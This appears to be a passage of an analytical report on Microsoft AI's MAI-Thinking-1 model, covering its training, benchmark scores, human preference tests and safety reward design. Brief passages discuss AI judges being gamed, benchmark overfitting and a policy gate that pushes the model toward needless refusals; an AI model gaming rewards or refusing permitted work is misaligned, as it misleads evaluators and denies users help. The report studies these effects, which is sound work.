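Declining, which earns 0, is best when *p* is below 50%. A hesitant answer is best between 50% and 75%, and a confident one above 75%. Training with these values would push the model to express doubt when it is likely to be wrong. The penalties set these thresholds, so the values Microsoft chose determine how cautious the model is.

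The practice questions covered both well-known and obscure facts, and some were built on a false assumption. The team prepared the reference answers in advance using a search system.

The team wrote a style guide that specifies a professional tone, few emojis, no flattering introductions and the important information first. AI judges scored each answer 0 for major problems, 1 for minor problems or 2 for none. This coarse scale worked better than finer ones and was harder to game.

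### What carried over between areas

The coding specialist also practised on science, mathematics and competitive programming problems, which made its training more stable and improved its software work and tool use. Practice as an agent, however, neither helped nor harmed the model on science problems. Microsoft AI gives no figures for either result.

Microsoft AI reports that its later Excel version of MAI-Code-1-Flash matches GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, according to user feedback. This is some further evidence that coding was a workable starting point for office tasks. Without a comparison model that skipped the coding stage, though, it is unclear how much of the skill carried over from coding.

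### Merging the specialists

Some developers merge models by averaging their parameters. Microsoft used self-distillation instead, training a single model on worked examples from all three specialists.

For science and coding, the team took correct attempts from several stages of each climb, with more from the later stages, and removed only those with badly broken reasoning. It filtered the helpfulness examples more strictly, because a correct answer could still be poorly written. The final mixture was:

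| Type of example | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Coding agents and tool use | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

The two columns differ because a science example was on average about 26 times as long as a helpfulness example. The team found that the number of examples mattered more than the number of tokens when balancing the mixture. Helpfulness and safety examples made up only 2% of the text, but the merged model did not get worse in either area.

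The merged model then went through a short final run of reinforcement learning, which used a version of the helpfulness and safety recipe to improve safety and style and to reduce unnecessary refusals. The model had already learned from the specialists' examples how to reason, although *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* says in its overview that this final stage taught it to do so.

During this run, performance on complex reasoning tasks slowly declined unless the team kept some science and coding problems in the mixture and allowed answers of up to 128,000 tokens. Huang suggests that the final run was meant to recover what the specialists had lost in the merger. Judging by Microsoft's account, however, the science and coding problems were there to prevent further losses. Huang's main question remains open because Microsoft publishes no direct comparison between the merged model and the three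 specialists.

The version Microsoft opened to the public in August may have had more training than the technical report describes. Microsoft AI says in the model's catalogue entry that it shortened the chains of thought used in training without reducing performance, and expanded the training in tool use, factual accuracy and avoiding unnecessary refusals. In the June report, by contrast, the team preferred randomly chosen chains of thought to the shortest ones. If the shortening came later, the public model may use fewer tokens than the one Microsoft tested for the report, and its scores may differ.

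## What the benchmark scores show

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare models. In its technical report, Microsoft AI compares MAI-Thinking-1 with seven rival models on eight public benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. MAI-Thinking-1 did not come first on any of them. Its scores were closest to those of DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from 2025.

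### The eight main tests

Three of the tests are mathematics competitions for school pupils. Microsoft used the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, each with 30 problems, and the February 2026 edition of HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. The model is graded only on its final answer, a number or a short expression, which it has to put in a marked box. Software extracts the answer and checks whether it is mathematically equal to the correct one, and an AI judge handles the cases the software can't.

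GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The answers are meant to be hard to find with a search engine. LiveCodeBench v6 has 1,055 competitive programming problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. The model writes one program for each, and the grader runs it on test cases.

The other three tests require the model to work as an agent. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and requests from popular Python projects. Human reviewers checked that each one is solvable and that its tests are fair. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 harder tasks. Many involve changes to several files, and some use languages other than Python. In both, the model succeeds if its code passes hidden tests, as in Microsoft's own training tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that the model must complete by typing commands into a terminal, such as configuring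 a system, analysing data or finding a security flaw. A program then checks the output or the final state of the machine.

For the agent tests, Microsoft used a simple program that ran each tool call, added the result to the text and let the model continue. An attempt ended when the model stopped calling tools, filled its 256,000-token context window or reached 1,000 steps. For the other five tests, the model could write up to 256,000 tokens per answer.

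All the scores below are percentages. A dash means that the rival's developer had not published a score.

| Model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 97.0 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 73.5 | 52.8 | 46.0 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 95.6 | — | — | 89.9 | — | 79.6 | — | 59.1 |
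| Opus 4.6 | 99.8 | — | — | 91.3 | — | 80.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | — | — | — | 92.8 | — | — | 57.7 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | — | 96.4 | 92.7 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.1 | — | — | 82.4 | 83.3 | 73.1 | — | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | — | — | 95.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 80.6 | 55.4 | 67.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | — | 95.3 | 82.6 | 86.2 | — | — | 58.4 | 69.0 |

MAI-Thinking-1 scores higher than its rival in six of the 35 comparisons the table allows. Four are against DeepSeek V3.2. The other two are against Sonnet 4.6 on AIME 2025 and against GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on HMMT.

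In the report, Microsoft AI describes these results fairly, writing that the model is in the competitive range but "does not lead the field". But in the text description for an image of the results table on the product page, it incorrectly says that MAI-Thinking-1 "scores highest in most benchmarks".

Microsoft AI claimed state-of-the-art performance in mathematics, knowledge and coding for the model's "weight class" when it opened the public preview in August. The obvious rival in that class is Kimi K2.6, which is a later version of Kimi K2 and almost the same size as MAI-Thinking-1. Kimi K2.6 scored higher on all seven tests for which both have scores, by 1.9 to 20.7 points. The claim could be true of the August version if further training improved it a lot, but the only mathematics scores in the updated post are from June.

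### Does it match Claude Opus 4.6?

Microsoft's best-known claim about the model is that it equals Claude Opus 4.6 at software engineering, but the wording varies by source. Microsoft AI calls the two "toe-to-toe" on SWE-Bench Pro in the launch post, and calls MAI-Thinking-1 "competitive with" Opus on the product page. A launch quotation in The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio* puts it "right alongside Opus 4.6". The technical report has the most modest version, that MAI-Thinking-1 "approaches" Opus on SWE-Bench Pro.

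The two models have published scores on five of the same tests:

| Test | Opus 4.6's lead in points | Approximate lead in problems |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.6 | 4 of 731 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.8 | 1 of 30 |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.1 | 14 of 198 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 7.3 | 37 of 500 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 19.4 | 17 of 89 |

On SWE-Bench Pro, the claim holds. A score on 731 tasks is uncertain because a different set of 731 similar tasks would have given a slightly different result. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, the standard error, is:

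$$\sqrt{\frac{0.528 \times (1 - 0.528)}{731}} \approx 0.018$$

That is 1.8 percentage points, three times the gap between the models. For practical purposes they tied.

But Opus 4.6 had the lowest SWE-Bench Pro score of the five rivals listed, and MAI-Thinking-1 scored just below it. DeepSeek V4 was 2.6 points ahead of MAI-Thinking-1, which could still be chance. GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were ahead by 4.9, 5.6 and 5.8 points, which is less likely to be chance. In the catalogue entry for the public preview, Microsoft AI made the broader claim that the model "matches frontier-model performance" on SWE-Bench Pro. The June scores do not support that, since GPT-5.4 was also a frontier model and scored higher.

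MAI-Thinking-1 matched Opus 4.6 on only one of three coding benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, which was also the one where Opus did worst against its other rivals. On SWE-Bench Verified, which has the same format, Opus solved about 37 more of the 500 tasks than MAI-Thinking-1 did.

### The low score on Terminal-Bench

MAI-Thinking-1's weakest result relative to its rivals was on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Five of the seven rival models beat it by more than 19 points, Sonnet 4.6 beat it by 13, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same.

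Microsoft AI says it never trained the model on tasks of this kind. During software engineering training, the model had only its command and editing tools, and the team built no training environments for terminal work. The score therefore reflects how well the model's general agent training carried over to a new kind of task.

This explanation is plausible. Terminal-Bench gave the model only the command tool it had practised with, but the tasks were less familiar, since fixing a bug in an existing project is poor preparation for setting up a server. Slowness can't be the reason, because Microsoft ignored the benchmark's time limits to keep server speed from affecting the result. A developer that kept to the limits would have had a harder test, so Microsoft's score may be a little generous in comparison.

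The same reasoning makes the SWE-Bench scores less impressive. Microsoft trained the model on 265,617 tasks of the same kind, then evaluated it on SWE-Bench with the same two tools. The scores therefore measure its performance on the type of task it trained on most. A company that uses the model for other agent work may get results closer to its Terminal-Bench score. If the rivals did train on terminal tasks, that training partly explains their lead, but it still benefits their customers.

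### Comparing scores from different laboratories

Microsoft tested its own model and took the rivals' scores from their developers' model cards and announcements. Labs differ in how long they let a model think, which tools and agent software they give it, and how many attempts they average, so a gap of a point or two between two labs' scores may reflect these choices rather than the models.

Microsoft's own results show how large the effect can be. The team repeated five of the tests with the maximum answer length halved to 128,000 tokens:

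| Test | Up to 128,000 tokens | Up to 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| AIME 2026 | 93.6 | 94.5 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 84.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.3 | 87.7 |

Raising the limit above 128,000 tokens hardly changed most scores, so the model rarely needs more than that. But on AIME 2025, the longer limit raised its score from 95.0% to 97.0%. Microsoft AI points out in its report that MAI-Thinking-1 beat Sonnet 4.6 on this exam. Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.6%, so MAI-Thinking-1 would have lost with the shorter limit.

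The lead was less than half a problem in any case. On a 30-problem exam, 97.0% is an average of 29.1 problems solved and 95.6% is 28.7. Averaging many attempts reduces the effect of luck, but 30 problems are still not a broad sample of mathematics. Microsoft AI says it averaged four runs unless stated otherwise. Four runs of 30 problems can give 96.7% or 97.5% but not 97.0%, so it probably used more runs for AIME.

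Microsoft AI gives yet another score, 95.9%, on a page presenting the model to Azure customers. The page may describe a different version, since it lists a context window of 200,000 tokens instead of 256,000. On the same page, Microsoft AI reports a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without explaining who graded the proofs or under what conditions. The benchmark tables in the technical report contain no Olympiad result.

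The main table also lacks 21 of the 56 possible scores for rivals, which affects the impression it gives. The launch featured MAI-Thinking-1's 97.0% on AIME 2025, but the table has scores on that test for only three of the seven rivals. Sonnet 4.6, the Anthropic model closest to MAI-Thinking-1 in ability, has no score on SWE-Bench Pro, AIME 2026, HMMT or LiveCodeBench. Microsoft could have filled some of these gaps, because it ran Sonnet on other benchmarks itself.

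### Saturated and contaminated tests

Saturation and contamination make older benchmarks less useful. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. It is contaminated when a model has seen the questions in training and may remember the answers.

AIME 2025 is close to saturated, since Opus 4.6 scored 99.8%. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed GPQA Diamond from its main index on 4 September because the test "has now been saturated". The legacy evaluations on its methodology page include GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge that Microsoft also used. The company began dropping such tests before Microsoft announced its model. The January version of the index replaced saturated knowledge tests with harder business tasks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence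 Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

MAI-Thinking-1 scores 1.9 points below the best model in the table on AIME 2026 and 10.3 points below the best on HMMT, which is harder. HMMT is probably the better guide to how the model compares with the leaders in mathematics, because top scores on AIME are so close to the maximum that there is little room for a gap to show.

Contamination is harder for outsiders to judge. Microsoft collected web pages until September 2025, after the 2025 AIME (held in February) and the newest LiveCodeBench problems (from April) were online. Its search for known test questions may have missed some.

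AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 help check for memorisation because they took place after Microsoft had collected its web pages and code. If the model had largely memorised AIME 2025, its score should have been much lower on AIME 2026. It was 2.5 points lower, or three quarters of a problem, which a slightly harder exam could easily explain. The 2026 problems could still have been in the reinforcement learning data, which drew on competition archives, but most of the model's ability at AIME is evidently real.

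SWE-Bench Pro is a greater concern, because Microsoft does not report removing its pull requests from the training data. A model that had memorised solutions to the Pro tasks should lose unusually few points between the easier test and Pro. MAI-Thinking-1 lost 20.7 points, Kimi K2.6 21.6, DeepSeek V4 25.2 and Opus 4.6 27.4. MAI-Thinking-1's drop is the smallest, but it is so close to Kimi's that it is weak evidence of contamination. It could also reflect training on tasks from a very wide range of projects.

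Testers increasingly avoid the problem by keeping questions secret. In version 5 of its index, released on 27 October, Artificial Analysis based 60% of the score on tests with private questions or unpublished answers, and it removed saturated and public questions from its own knowledge test. All eight benchmarks in Microsoft's main table are public.

### Where Microsoft tested Sonnet 4.6 itself

For a second group of benchmarks, Microsoft found that many laboratories publish no scores. It therefore ran Sonnet 4.6 in its own test system, with the maximum reasoning effort and length. This removes most of the differences in set-up, although a competitor ran the tests. Leaving aside safety, the results were:

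| Area | Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 85 | 87 |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA Verified | 31 | 29 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 69 | 50 |
| Following instructions | AdvancedIF | 85 | 86 |
| Following instructions | MultiChallenge | 53 | 57 |
| Long documents | GraphWalks | 90 | 96 |
| Long documents | LongBench v2 | 61 | 66 |
| Long documents | CorpusQA | 82 | 79 |
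| Using tools | BFCL v3 | 72 | 76 |
| Honesty | LongFact | 98 | 98 |
| Honesty | TruthfulQA | 88 | 88 |
| Health | HealthBench Professional | 35 | 38 |
| Health | MedXpertQA | 43 | 49 |

Microsoft AI calls MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet comparable on most of these tests, which is reasonable, since their scores differ by 4 points or less on nine of the 13. Still, Sonnet scored higher on eight tests and MAI-Thinking-1 on three.

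The 19-point lead on IFBench is by far the largest gap. This benchmark measures whether a model follows precise instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and covers 58 kinds of constraint. Microsoft trained the model with rewards from similar checking programs. Some of these were open-source, and the team cites two sources for them, one of which is the paper that introduced IFBench. Microsoft AI does not say whether the training included any of the benchmark's own constraints, but either way the model was trained intensively on this type of instruction.

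MAI-Thinking-1 was slightly behind Sonnet on the other two instruction tests, AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge, which use AI judges to assess longer conversations with more complicated requests. It trailed by 4 points on MultiChallenge even though the team had partly modelled its training conversations on that benchmark. The instruction tests together suggest that the model is very good at obeying countable rules and about as good as Sonnet at following instructions in general.

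On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, both models answered less than a third correctly. Either model is therefore better used with a search tool or the relevant documents when users need obscure facts. The health scores are also low in absolute terms. HealthBench Professional uses 525 conversations between medical experts and language models, and an AI judge scores each reply against criteria written by physicians, with a penalty for length. MedXpertQA has 2,450 specialist questions with ten options each, so Sonnet's 6-point lead there amounts to nearly 150 questions.

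### Working with long documents

Microsoft advertises a context window large enough for a 600-page document, but a model can accept a document that long without using it well. GraphWalks tests this with a long list of connections between points in a network. The model must combine details from across the list to work out which points can be reached from a given point, or which points lead to it. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 90 and Sonnet scored 96 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which is half of MAI-Thinking-1's maximum.

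Sonnet beat MAI-Thinking-1 by 5 points on LongBench v2, which consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Microsoft used only the 408 questions that fit in the context window. MAI-Thinking-1 led Sonnet by 3 points on CorpusQA, where the model writes its own answers to questions about a collection of documents and GPT-5.4 grades them.

Microsoft left a fourth long-document test, MRCR, out of its results because it concluded that the test is easy to overfit, meaning that targeted practice can raise a model's score without making the model better at anything else. MRCR measures whether a model can count and copy items scattered through a very long conversation. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60%, against 95% for the best model. The team then trained a much smaller model from the same family on 1,000 artificial examples of the task. The smaller model's score rose above 90%, but the team found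 no evidence of wider benefits.

Microsoft had an interest in dropping a benchmark on which its model did badly, but it published the score and its reasons. If training on 1,000 examples can lift a small model above 90%, a high MRCR score may reflect the developer's choice of training data more than the model's reading ability. The experiment also suggests that the network's design, in which most layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, did not cause MAI-Thinking-1's low score.

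### Measurements since the public preview

During the private preview, *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own* noted that nobody had published an independent evaluation of MAI-Thinking-1. As of early December 2026, nearly four months after the public preview began, there still appear to be no outside scores for its accuracy, speed or token use.

Two benchmarks that compared many models did not include MAI-Thinking-1. *BixBench3* (2026), which tests research tasks in computational biology, covered 13 models in August, when MAI-Thinking-1 had just opened to the public and may have been too new to include. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, covered 20 models in October from companies in the United States, China and Europe, but none from Microsoft.

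It is hard to estimate from the model's June scores how it would do on current tests. The current index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, uses nine tests, none of which is among the 21 in the two tables above. The closest match is a later version of Terminal-Bench. When version 5 of the index came out, that test and a set of scientific tasks also done in a terminal together made up a quarter of it. MAI-Thinking-1 was weakest at terminal work, so a ranking based on its AIME score would probably be too high.

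The public model also runs under different conditions from the one Microsoft tested. Microsoft AI's catalogue entry lists an output limit of 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the maximum used for the main mathematics and science results. If the chain of thought counts towards that limit, as it usually does, users cannot reproduce those results exactly. Scores on the hardest problems would fall most, although Microsoft says it trained the public version to reason more briefly, which should help. The coding scores do not depend on longer answers, because Microsoft allowed the model only 8,000 tokens per step on the SWE-Bench tests and 32,000 on Terminal-Bench.

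## What the human preference test shows

A benchmark can show whether a model's answer is right, but not whether people prefer it to a competitor's. Microsoft AI therefore had professional raters from Surge AI compare answers from MAI-Thinking-1 with those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The raters slightly preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet but clearly preferred Opus to MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft mentioned only the Sonnet result in its launch post.

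### How the test worked

The 1,276 tasks were all in English, and 30% were conversations of more than one turn. Experts wrote some of the tasks to cover a planned list of everyday uses, and the rest came from the logs of consumer Copilot. Microsoft AI removed log entries that contained personal information, lacked context or tried to trick the model. It also removed any that needed a coding environment, image generation or outside tools.

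Open questions, brainstorming and advice, and writing made up about 40% of the set. About another third covered structured problem-solving, extracting information, academic help, drawing insights and summarising. About one task in seven was chit-chat, role-play, entertainment or personal support. Programming had no category of its own, so the test provides little evidence about it, though this is where Microsoft most often compares the model with Opus.

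The raters were native English speakers who had passed screening tests in skills such as fact-checking and reading comprehension. For each task, they saw two unlabelled answers and marked each as having no, minor or major issues in five areas: following instructions, factual accuracy, conciseness and relevance, completeness, and style and tone. They used a search engine to check facts. They then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale, from −1.5 if MAI-Thinking-1's answer was much worse to 1.5 if it was much better.

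### Why developers use such tests

Microsoft AI argues that human preferences show directly whether better benchmark scores lead to a better experience for users. Surge AI, which sells these evaluations, adds that a model can score well and still be annoying to use, for example by giving a long reply to someone who wanted a short one.

An independent study supports asking people to compare answers rather than grade them one at a time. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks. Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two answers picked the better one 67% of the time. When they scored answers against an expert checklist instead, the better one scored higher only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for a checklist.

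### The results

Positive numbers in the lower rows favour MAI-Thinking-1.

| Measure | Against Sonnet 4.6 | Against Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 49% | 43% |
| Tied | 6% | 5% |
| Lost | 45% | 52% |
| Overall preference (−1.5 to 1.5) | 0.07 ± 0.06 | −0.07 ± 0.06 |
| Following instructions (−1 to 1) | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.04 ± 0.02 |
| Factual accuracy (−1 to 1) | −0.02 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.02 |
| Conciseness and relevance (−1 to 1) | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
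| Completeness (−1 to 1) | −0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.02 ± 0.02 |
| Style and tone (−1 to 1) | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.02 |

The overall differences are small. Neighbouring points on the seven-point scale are 0.5 apart, so an average of 0.07 is about a seventh of one step.

MAI-Thinking-1 beat Sonnet on conciseness and style, and the two models tied, within the margin of error, on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. MAI-Thinking-1 also beat Opus on conciseness and style, but lost on accuracy and following instructions, and lost overall. Conciseness and style alone were therefore not enough to win raters' overall preference, but they probably decided the comparison with Sonnet because the two models were so close on the other measures.

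### Could the lead over Sonnet be chance?

Suppose each task received one rating. MAI-Thinking-1 then won about 625 comparisons against Sonnet and lost about 574. A sign test leaves out the ties and asks how often a gap this large would appear if every other comparison were a coin toss:

$$z = \frac{625 - 574}{\sqrt{625 + 574}} \approx 1.5$$

By convention, a result is statistically significant if *z* is more than 1.96 from zero. At a *z* of 1.5, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Microsoft rounded its percentages, but the unrounded figures could raise *z* to 1.84 at most. Against Opus, the same calculation gives about 549 wins to 664 losses and a *z* of −3.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about once in a thousand tests.

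The average preference leads to a slightly different conclusion for Sonnet. If "± 0.06" marks a 95% confidence interval, the average lies between 0.01 and 0.13, which just excludes zero. Microsoft AI doesn't define the symbol, but the other common meaning, one standard error, doesn't fit. The standard error over 1,276 independent tasks would be at most 1.5/√1,276, or 0.042, even if every rating were at either extreme of the scale.

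The two methods disagree because the average also counts how strongly the raters felt. If the wins and losses against Sonnet had been equally strong, a lead of 4 percentage points could produce an average of 0.07 only if the typical rating were 1.75, which is above the scale's maximum. Rounding could lower that to 1.3, which is still close to the maximum. Raters probably felt a little more strongly when they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 than when they preferred Sonnet, which raised the average clearly above zero.

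The test was also too small to measure such a narrow lead reliably. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for the number of comparisons needed, leaving out ties, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Here *δ* is the winner's share minus one half. MAI-Thinking-1 won 52.1% of its decisive comparisons with Sonnet, so *δ* is 0.021 and the rule requires about 5,800 comparisons. Microsoft had about 1,200. The gap with Opus was wider, so *δ* is 0.047 and the rule requires about 1,170 comparisons, roughly the number Microsoft had.

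Lee warns that an inconclusive test does not prove two models equal. But the average preference limits how different they can be. Even the top of its range, 0.13, is only about a quarter of a step in MAI-Thinking-1's favour.

### What Microsoft does not report

These calculations assume one rating per task, but Microsoft AI does not report how many ratings each task received. Several ratings per task would make each result less noisy, although ratings of the same two answers are not fully independent.

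The number of tasks each person rated also matters. Someone who likes short answers will tend to favour the more concise model every time, so a hundred ratings from that person are less informative than one rating each from a hundred people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for raters' habits across tasks makes results less significant and raises the number of raters needed. On one dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100. The lead over Sonnet is small enough that increasing the margin of error from 0.06 to 0.07 would make the interval reach zero.

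Microsoft AI says the raters agreed strongly, but gives no figure. Agreement can be modest even among experts. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers sided with the majority of their colleagues 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Microsoft also does not say which reasoning settings the Claude models used in this test, though it ran Sonnet at maximum effort for its benchmarks. Arena (2026), the public voting site formerly called LMArena, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In its text ranking of 22 November, Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 at high effort and 1,496 in its standard entry. On the scale such sites use, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds of winning, so a 7-point lead means winning 51% of the time. This effect is small, but it is about half the size of MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet.

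### Style and length

People who compare answers may reward an answer for how it looks. Surge AI argues that casual voters on LMArena skim the answers and choose the one with more text, bold headings and emojis. It checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. That check relied on Surge's own judgment, and the company sells the trained raters it recommends as the alternative.

Better evidence comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. It estimated how each answer's formatting, length and vocabulary were related to winning, controlling for the other features and for the model that wrote the answer. Answers with more bold text (by one standard deviation) had 11% higher odds of winning, and answers with more varied vocabulary had 17% higher odds.

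In an otherwise even contest, 11% higher odds mean winning 52.6% of the time. MAI-Thinking-1 won 52.1% of its decisive comparisons with Sonnet. A difference in formatting could therefore produce a lead of that size, at least among casual voters. Surge's raters had training and checked facts, which should make them harder to sway. On Compar:IA, the effect of bold text also fell from 16% to 3% in conversations of several turns.

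Zilinskas and colleagues do not conclude that such preferences are a mistake. When they adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 models moved by ten places or more, but the new ranking did not match ability benchmarks any better than the old one. Good formatting can make an answer easier to use, and better models may format their answers better.

Length raises the same problem. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study tended to prefer longer answers, and the better answers were usually longer. The researchers rewrote the weaker answers to reverse the difference in length, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance success in picking the better answer was associated with length. In legal work, however, a longer answer may also be more thorough.

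The raters found MAI-Thinking-1 more concise than either Claude model, so a bias towards long answers would probably have hurt it. But the test's design may have favoured it. Two of the five areas the raters had to mark, conciseness and style, concern presentation, and they marked these just before giving their overall preference. That may have led them to give presentation more weight than an ordinary user would.

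### Testing what the model was trained to do

Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 to do well on much the same kind of judgement. It trained the reward model on human ratings, and its AI judges used the same three levels for style issues as Surge's raters. The team trained style on prompts from Copilot logs, suppliers and Arena conversations, and looked for more examples in areas where the model was weak. It also used human evaluations to choose the mixture of examples for merging the three specialists.

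Training on human ratings can change a model's style considerably. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training a model with a reward model built from ratings of English answers made its replies much longer and added more headings, bold text and lists. A reward model built from multilingual ratings made replies slightly shorter. The conciseness scores suggest that Microsoft's limits on answer length prevented a similar change in MAI-Thinking-1.

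Microsoft was right to train its assistant to give answers people like. But Anthropic did not tune Claude to Copilot's users or Microsoft's style guide, so MAI-Thinking-1's small lead over Sonnet may shrink among people who ask for different things or prefer a different style.

There do not appear to be any public votes on this model to check the result against. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) includes Microsoft's image models but, up to 26 October, has no entry for MAI-Thinking-1. Opus 4.6 was a strong opponent, judging by Arena's votes. It still ranked seventh of 427 models in November, ahead of several newer ones. MAI-Thinking-1's 52% to 43% loss to it is equivalent to about 33 points on Arena's scale, roughly the gap between first and fifteenth place.

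### Which version of the claim is right

Microsoft has described the Sonnet result in several ways. In the launch post, it says "users preferred" MAI-Thinking-1, although the raters were professionals doing assigned tasks. On the product page, Microsoft AI says raters preferred the model "across single and multi-turn tasks", but the technical report doesn't give separate results for the two types of task. On its page for Azure customers, Microsoft AI instead says users rated the model "at parity with Claude Sonnet 4.6".

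"At parity" describes the data most accurately. The average rating makes "preferred" defensible if it is qualified with "slightly", because the difference between wins and losses could be due to chance. The technical report is the only one of these sources to say that the same raters preferred Opus 4.6, which is the clearer of the two results.

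## Training and testing for safety

A language model can do harm if it answers requests it should refuse, and it is of little use if it refuses requests it should answer. Either error is easy to remove alone, by refusing everything or refusing nothing. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 to avoid both errors together, then tested it for both. In Microsoft's own tests, the model resisted misuse in conversation about as well as its American rivals. The company published far less about the model's safety as an agent, although it sells the model for that use.

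### Two defects in one reward

The safety training used harmful prompts and borderline prompts. A harmful prompt asks for something Microsoft's policies wholly or partly prohibit. The model should refuse, or decline the unsafe part and offer a safer alternative. Suppliers and Microsoft's testers wrote some of these prompts, and automated attack programs produced others.

A borderline prompt, such as a carer's question about which medicines are dangerous together, touches on a sensitive subject but has an acceptable answer. The model should answer these prompts helpfully, within limits. The team kept a collection of them from earlier versions and added suitable ones from its other training data.

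AI judges gave each answer three scores:

- **Policy compliance:** whether the answer breaks Microsoft's rules.
- **Engagement:** whether the model refused, partly refused or helped as it should have. Needless refusals lower this score, and so does helping with a severe request.
- **Style:** whether the tone suits the subject. An answer about self-harm, for example, should acknowledge the person's difficulty without moralising.

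The team combined these with the score from its general reward model. A plain weighted average turned out to be unsafe, because a well-written answer could earn enough for quality to make up for breaking the rules. An invented example with equal weights shows how:

| Score (0 to 1) | Polished answer that breaks policy | Clumsy refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0 | 1 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 1 |
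| Style | 1 | 0.2 |
| General quality | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Training on the average would favour the answer that breaks policy. The team therefore put a gate in front of it:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\min} & \text{if the answer breaks policy} \\ \text{weighted average of the scores} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the gate, the polished answer gets the minimum and the clumsy refusal keeps its 0.58.

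In an audit by Microsoft AI, the general reward model gave 87.8% of policy-breaking answers a score of at least 3 out of 5. The company does not report how many acceptable answers reached 3, so it is unclear whether the model scored violations any lower than acceptable answers. A separate graded safety score was also an unreliable substitute for the policy verdict. The correlation between the two was only 0.29, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

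The gate has two drawbacks. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so if every answer breaks policy, they all get the minimum reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. And if the judge wrongly flags a good answer, that answer loses its reward, which pushes the model towards caution. Microsoft AI does not publish the judge's error rate.

In its launch post, Microsoft AI calls unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal "defects in the same reward construction". They do share a reward, but the penalties are unequal. An answer that breaks policy loses the whole reward, while a needless refusal mainly loses points for engagement. When the model can't tell whether answering would break policy, refusing therefore risks less of the reward. The borderline prompts counter this tendency, as does the final training run, which the team used partly to reduce needless refusals.

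### Safety and helpfulness compared with Sonnet 4.6

Microsoft AI built an internal test to measure the two errors separately. The prompts came from public safety benchmarks, consumer Copilot logs and outside suppliers. AI judges first classify each request by policy area, sensitivity, apparent intent and purpose, and look for attempts to disguise it. Another judge then describes how the model should respond, and a grader compares the model's answer with that description.

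For highly sensitive requests, the safety score is the share of answers that the judge rates above 3 on a five-point scale. The helpfulness score is the share of low-risk requests that the model answers without refusing or hedging. It does not measure how good those answers are.

Microsoft AI reports that MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm. Its largest leads were on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) subjects, self-harm, and elections and politics. The other categories were hate, cyber harm, illegal content, sexual content and regulated goods. Microsoft counts a category as a lead if the model was safer "and/or" more helpful, so it may not have been better on both measures in all five.

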